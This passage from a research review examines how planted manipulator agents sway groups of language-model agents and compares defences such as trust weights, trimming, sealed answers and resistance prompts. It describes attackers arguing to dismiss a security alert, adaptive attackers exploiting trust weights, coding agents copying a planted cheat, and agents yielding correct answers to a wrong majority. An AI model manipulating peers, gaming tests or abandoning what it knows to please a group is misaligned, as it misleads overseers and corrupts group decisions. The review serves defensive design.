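Making agents more resistant to all their peers doesn't replace judging each peer individually. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that increased resistance regardless of which answers were correct. It suppressed both harmful and helpful changes of answer, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

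### The closest test of the reversal

Magistrali and Shani's security experiment comes closest to showing a reversal. For one borderline alert, they replaced three of the 12 agents with committed ones that argued for dismissing it. During the attack, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert rose by 21 percentage points when they could see only one another's decisions, but fell by two points when they could also see one another's reasons. The attack had less effect with reasons visible in all eight pairs of runs.

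The two-point fall would be absolute backfire if it were real, but it is small, and outcomes varied considerably between runs when reasons were visible. The fall was also measured against the same group before the attack, so it includes any change that would have happened without attackers.

Varying the number of attackers produced no reversal either. On a second alert, with honest reasons hidden, the average probability of dismissal was 61 percent with two attackers, 66 percent with four and 68 percent with five. With reasons visible, it stayed roughly the same at every number of attackers. That result came from only four runs at each level, and it would show only that extra attackers had no effect, which is a weaker finding than marginal backfire.

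A follow-up experiment supplied the missing baseline by continuing each group both with and without six attackers. Seeing genuine reasons reduced the attackers' effect, but the attackers still made dismissal more likely. The reasons also made groups more likely to dismiss the alert when there was no attack. As a result, groups that saw genuine reasons reached a lasting majority for dismissal an average of 39 rounds earlier than groups that saw random words of the same length.

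Where visible reasons did help, they gave agents honest arguments to weigh against the attackers' case. Suspicion probably wasn't the cause, because the prompts rewarded agents for matching their partners and, in the first of these experiments, described the attackers as senior experts, which if anything encouraged trust.

No study appears to have tested the reversal directly in language-model agents. Such a test would need agents that know some of their peers may be plants and can guess which choice those plants would favour. The security task could meet the second condition, because an intruder would want alerts dismissed. If the agents knew how common intruders were, calibrated learners would give less weight to every dismissal, including honest ones, and full weight to every escalation. It is not yet known whether language models would do the same.

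## What can designers and overseers of agent groups rely on?

The most dependable protections use evidence from outside the group about who is right, such as questions with known answers or work that agents can check for themselves. The least dependable is counting on a manipulator's stubbornness to backfire. Other measures limit how far a planted agent can move the rest, but they also limit what honest agents learn from one another.

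### Why not count on backfire?

Backfire among calibrated learners depends on the learners knowing what share of the group are manipulators, and an overseer who suspects planted agents seldom knows how many there are. The overseer would also have to know which choice the manipulators favour. Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time, as before, and an overseer makes the agents slightly suspicious of one action. If the few manipulators present push that action, a bad item's chance of winning falls from 15.5 to 13.8 percent. If they push the other action, the chance rises to 24.9 percent. The overseer would need to guess correctly about 85 percent of the time to lower a bad item's chance of winning on average. Even a correct guess would make the group reject more good items.

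Manipulators that can watch the group may also stop repeating an action once it no longer helps them, so an overseer can't rely on their manipulation to keep backfiring.

### Trust based on past answers

Abedini and colleagues tested a defence that discounts particular agents instead of a suspect action. A system owner includes some questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent gives before hearing from the others. The owner turns these scores into trust weights and attaches them to the agents' messages. Each recipient is prompted to rank its peers by trust, add up the weights behind each option and follow the option with the highest total, even if another has more votes.

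In the simplest version, agents answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's weight is the square of the fraction it gets right. An agent that gets eight right has a weight of 0.64, and one that gets two right has a weight of 0.04. In the earlier example of six fully connected agents, if the five honest agents each have a weight of 0.64 and the attacker has a weight of 0.04, the honest agents' belief in the false answer falls from 16.7 percent to about 1.5 percent.

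Ten questions are a rough test, though. An honest agent that is right 70 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of getting five or fewer right. Its weight would then be 0.25 or less, instead of the 0.49 its true accuracy would give it.

A second version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions. A third combines the warm-up with these updates. The table shows how often honest agents went from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the attacker's possible positions. Unlike the simple attacker, the adaptive one takes the defence into account.

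| Model | No defence, simple attacker | Fixed weights, simple attacker | Fixed weights, adaptive attacker | Updated weights, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust weights worked well against a simple attacker but made every model much more vulnerable to an adaptive one. The agents had instructions to follow trusted peers, so an attacker with a high weight had more influence than it would have had under equal weights. Updating the weights removed most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they had with no defence against a simple attacker. An owner who uses trust weights therefore has to keep testing the agents while the weights are in use.

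The defence seems to have worked even when the attacker was at the hub of a star network. In the averaging model, trust weights can't help there, because the outer agents hear nobody else. With GPT-5 mini, the attack success rate averaged over all attacker positions fell to 2 percent, so hub attackers must have succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. The outer agents probably fell back on their own answers, which the averaging model's fixed weights don't allow.

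It is less clear how much the defence hinders cooperation. Abedini and colleagues argue that, unlike making every agent more stubborn, it doesn't stop honest groups from reaching agreement. But their success rate covers only questions that all the honest agents get right when there is no attacker, so it can't show how often a low-weight agent would have corrected the others. The defence also needs a central owner who knows some of the answers, and an agent that scores poorly on one kind of question could lose its influence on another kind in which it is an expert.

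### Ignoring the extremes

Engineers have long studied a protection that needs no owner, no past record and no way to identify manipulators. In 2013, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out which networks it protects. The designer first chooses F, the number of misbehaving agents that the group should withstand. In every round, each agent then does the following:

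1. It lists the numbers its neighbours have sent.
2. From those above its own number it removes the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest of those below its own.
3. It averages the remaining numbers with its own.

Suppose A, B, C and D estimate a quantity whose true value is 20, and E is stubborn. All five hear one another, and F is 1. The table shows the first round for two values of E.

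| Agent | Starts at | Averages, if E repeats 80 | Moves to | Averages, if E repeats 22 | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 20.0 | 17, 19, 21, 22 | 19.8 |
| B | 19 | 19, 21, 23 | 21.0 | 19, 21, 22 | 20.7 |
| C | 21 | 19, 21, 23 | 21.0 | 19, 21, 22 | 20.7 |
| D | 23 | 19, 21, 23 | 21.0 | 19, 21, 22, 23 | 21.3 |

If E repeats 80, every honest agent removes that number in every round, and the group settles at 21. Under plain averaging, it would have settled at 80. E still has a small effect, because the agents remove 80 from the top and the honest 17 from the bottom, which leaves nothing to balance the honest 23. The effect would be the same if E repeated 80,000.

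If E repeats 22, A, B and C remove D's honest 23 in the first round, and all four averages include E's number. By the second round, the honest numbers have moved closer together and 22 is the highest, so the agents start removing it. They settle at about 20.9.

Trimming guarantees only that the group ends up between the lowest and highest honest starting numbers. This protects the group well when honest agents nearly agree, but much less when they don't. If the four honest agents start at 10, 20, 60 and 70, their average is 40. A stubborn agent can bring the group to about 31 by repeating 20, or to about 49 by repeating 60. If the group has to decide whether the quantity exceeds 40, the stubborn agent can therefore determine the answer.

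The guarantee also depends on the network. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact condition for up to F manipulators that each send the same number to everyone. For every two groups of agents with no members in common, either everyone in one of the groups must hear at least F + 1 agents outside it, or at least F + 1 agents across both groups must each hear that many from outside their own group. Five agents that all hear one another meet the condition when F is 1 or 2. No network can meet it if half or more of its agents are manipulators.

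Agents with many connections can still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent hears its whole group and two members of the other. If F is 2 and the groups start at 10 and 30, every agent removes both numbers from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even without manipulators. Star networks also fail when F is 1, because an outer agent removes the hub's number whenever it differs from its own and so learns nothing. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that real networks may have trouble meeting such conditions.

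Trimming can be used with language models only if a separate program removes messages before the agents read them and the answers lie on a scale. With yes-or-no answers, the rule amounts to ignoring the first F peers who disagree, so a single honest dissenter would never change anyone's mind.

### Judging before listening

Cascades form because agents see others' choices before making their own. If every agent submits an answer before seeing any others, each honest answer reflects that agent's own evidence, and a planted answer counts only once.

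In the sequential model, two manipulators at the head of the queue always win against naive learners. Suppose instead that 11 agents, two of them manipulators, submit sealed answers and the majority decides. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, a bad item wins 27.0 percent of the time. With 21 agents, two of them manipulators, it wins 8.4 percent of the time. Sealed answers also help without manipulators. A majority of 11 honest agents chooses a bad item 7.8 percent of the time, about half as often as the sequential group does.

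*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how group identity affects conformity, recommends collecting independent judgments in this way before agents see their peers' answers. The drawback is that each agent has to do the whole task without using what the others have found. A designer can recover some of the benefit of sharing by letting the agents talk afterwards, but must store the first answers, because discussion soon reduces the differences between them.

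Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much of this loss comes from discussion. They gave 25 agents different personas and had each write a first statement on a contested topic without seeing the others'. They then compared the agents after ten rounds of group discussion with the same agents continuing alone. The groups ended with less varied opinions in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 group runs every agent that still took a side took the same one. But the agents working alone also lost 44 percent of their variance on average, so part of the loss came from the models themselves.

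Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their differences. The one that preserved the most variety showed each agent its peers' arguments in two different orders, and let it change its position only if both orders moved it the same way. It also gave agents that had stopped changing their minds an argument for the other side. All three methods mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round, and none prevented it.

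*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that after yielding to a majority, agents still represented the fact behind their original answer. But an overseer who reads only the agents' messages would see agreement.

Sealed answers don't make agents' errors independent. The calculations above assume this independence among honest agents, which is unlikely for copies of the same model. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that different models also choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, and that the most accurate models do so most often.

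### Making agents harder to persuade

A designer might instead train or prompt agents to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested prompts of this kind on 23 models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that its peers had all given a different answer. They measured resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

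When four peers gave the same wrong answer, models with no special prompt abandoned 22.8 percent of their correct answers on broad-knowledge questions, 54.8 percent on hard science questions, and 71.0 percent on short factual questions.

Of the five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, those that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. Reflection, the strongest earlier method, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on the broad-knowledge questions and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own prompt to avoid this trade-off, telling models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and still lowered receptivity by 10.7.

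Whether such a prompt helps overall depends on how often the peers are wrong. Reflection helps when a correct agent meets a wrong peer and hurts when a wrong agent meets a correct peer. On the broad-knowledge questions, it preserves more correct answers than it loses only if the first situation is about twice as common as the second. On the short factual questions, where it gained 10.0 points in the first situation and lost 8.0 in the second, the first needs to be only 0.8 times as common. Planted agents make the first situation more common, so the best level of resistance depends partly on the share of manipulators, which the designer usually doesn't know.

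Step-by-step reasoning is the exception mentioned earlier, for questions whose answers a model can work out. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in mathematics, physical science and similar subjects, but neither changed clearly in subjects that mostly require recall. The trade-off between the two remained on the hard science questions, which these models seldom solved, because working through a problem helps only if the model can do it correctly.

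Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would help in more cases, since the agent wouldn't need to derive the answer itself, but they didn't test this. They used scripted peers and a single exchange, so the size of the trade-off could differ in a long discussion.

### When most of the group is wrong

Agreement among agents may not mean they are right if most of their sources are biased in the same direction. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) examines this problem. In their model, an agent never sees the true reward and learns from evaluators who rate its actions. If the biased ratings favour a worse action, an agent that learns to maximize its average rating will eventually choose that action nearly every time, and more ratings only make it more consistent. Ghasemi and Crowley call this permanent gap between the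 learned goal and the true one "objective decoupling".

Taking the median rating instead of the average doesn't help once more than half of the evaluators share the bias. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard way of estimating evaluators' reliability from how well they agree with one another, doesn't help either, because it rates the honest minority as unreliable when most evaluators are wrong together. In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, it did very well with 20 percent of evaluators biased but failed with 60 percent.

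Their alternative is to check evaluators against a few facts the agent can verify, such as whether an action broke a safety rule. Every evaluator starts with the same weight. At each check, the agent multiplies an evaluator's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the gap between the evaluator's rating and the verified value, and η sets how fast trust changes. The agent then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

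Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased, their ratings are one point further from the verified value than the honest ratings are, and η is 0.5. The biased evaluators start with 80 percent of the total weight. They have about 47 percent after three checks and less than 3 percent after ten. Their majority delays the correction by only a few checks.

In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid that contained a goal, dangerous lava and a worthless "candy" square, which 80 percent of evaluators praised. Agents that used the average or median rating headed for the candy. An agent that checked its evaluators learned to stop trusting the majority and reached the goal safely. The same method taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop even though 80 percent of evaluators rewarded it for standing still.

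The method works only if at least some evaluators are honest and their ratings are closer to the verified values than the biased ratings are. The checks must also be right on average, and biases up to about twice the size of the checks' own random error can remain. Ghasemi and Crowley wrote their checks by hand, which they regard as the main limitation. Their evaluators were simple simulated sources, so the results don't show how well language-model agents would follow such weights.

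### What if the stubborn agent is right?

Any rule that discounts persistent agents will also discount an honest one that has good evidence and refuses to give in. In Banerjee's restaurant story, the group would have done better if a few people had stubbornly followed their own hints. In Vaid's experiments with coding agents, a warning from a single peer prevented most copying of a planted cheat.

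An overseer can learn little from persistence alone about whether an agent is honest or a manipulator. Suppose manipulators always hold out against the group, and 5 percent of honest agents do so because they have strong evidence. If 1 percent of all agents are manipulators, about 83 percent of the agents that hold out are honest. If 10 percent are manipulators, only about 31 percent of the agents that hold out are honest. An overseer who knows neither the share of manipulators nor how often honest agents hold out can't tell how much to discount a persistent agent.

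Trimming removes outlying readings whether they are right or wrong. If E's reading of 80 had been the only correct one in the earlier example, the others would still have removed it. Prompts that make agents more resistant to influence also make the rest of the group less likely to accept a correction. Questions with known answers and checks against verified facts work better because they measure accuracy. A persistent agent with a good record is then given more weight, and even two honest evaluators in ten can prevail.

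Honest dissenters are also worth protecting because they help other agents keep their own correct answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, models abandoned fewer of their correct answers when one peer among the wrong ones was right. The share abandoned fell from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on broad-knowledge questions and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on short factual ones. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had little effect. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which studied moral questions, found that three of five more capable models were more confident in their position with one ally against two opponents than with three supporters and no opponents.

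A dissenter's identity can weaken or reverse this effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave models group identities and found that a correct dissenter from the opposing group pushed models further towards a wrong consensus. Hiding group labels might therefore help dissenters who are right, though an overseer would still need to know which agent had said what.

Persistent disagreement is a better reason to check a claim than to discount the agent that makes it. If no check is available, an overseer can still limit a lone dissenter's influence. In the security task described earlier, for example, one agent's objection could be enough to send an alert to a human reviewer, but never to dismiss the alert. An honest dissenter could then stop the group from overlooking an attack, and a planted one could do little more than waste the reviewer's time.
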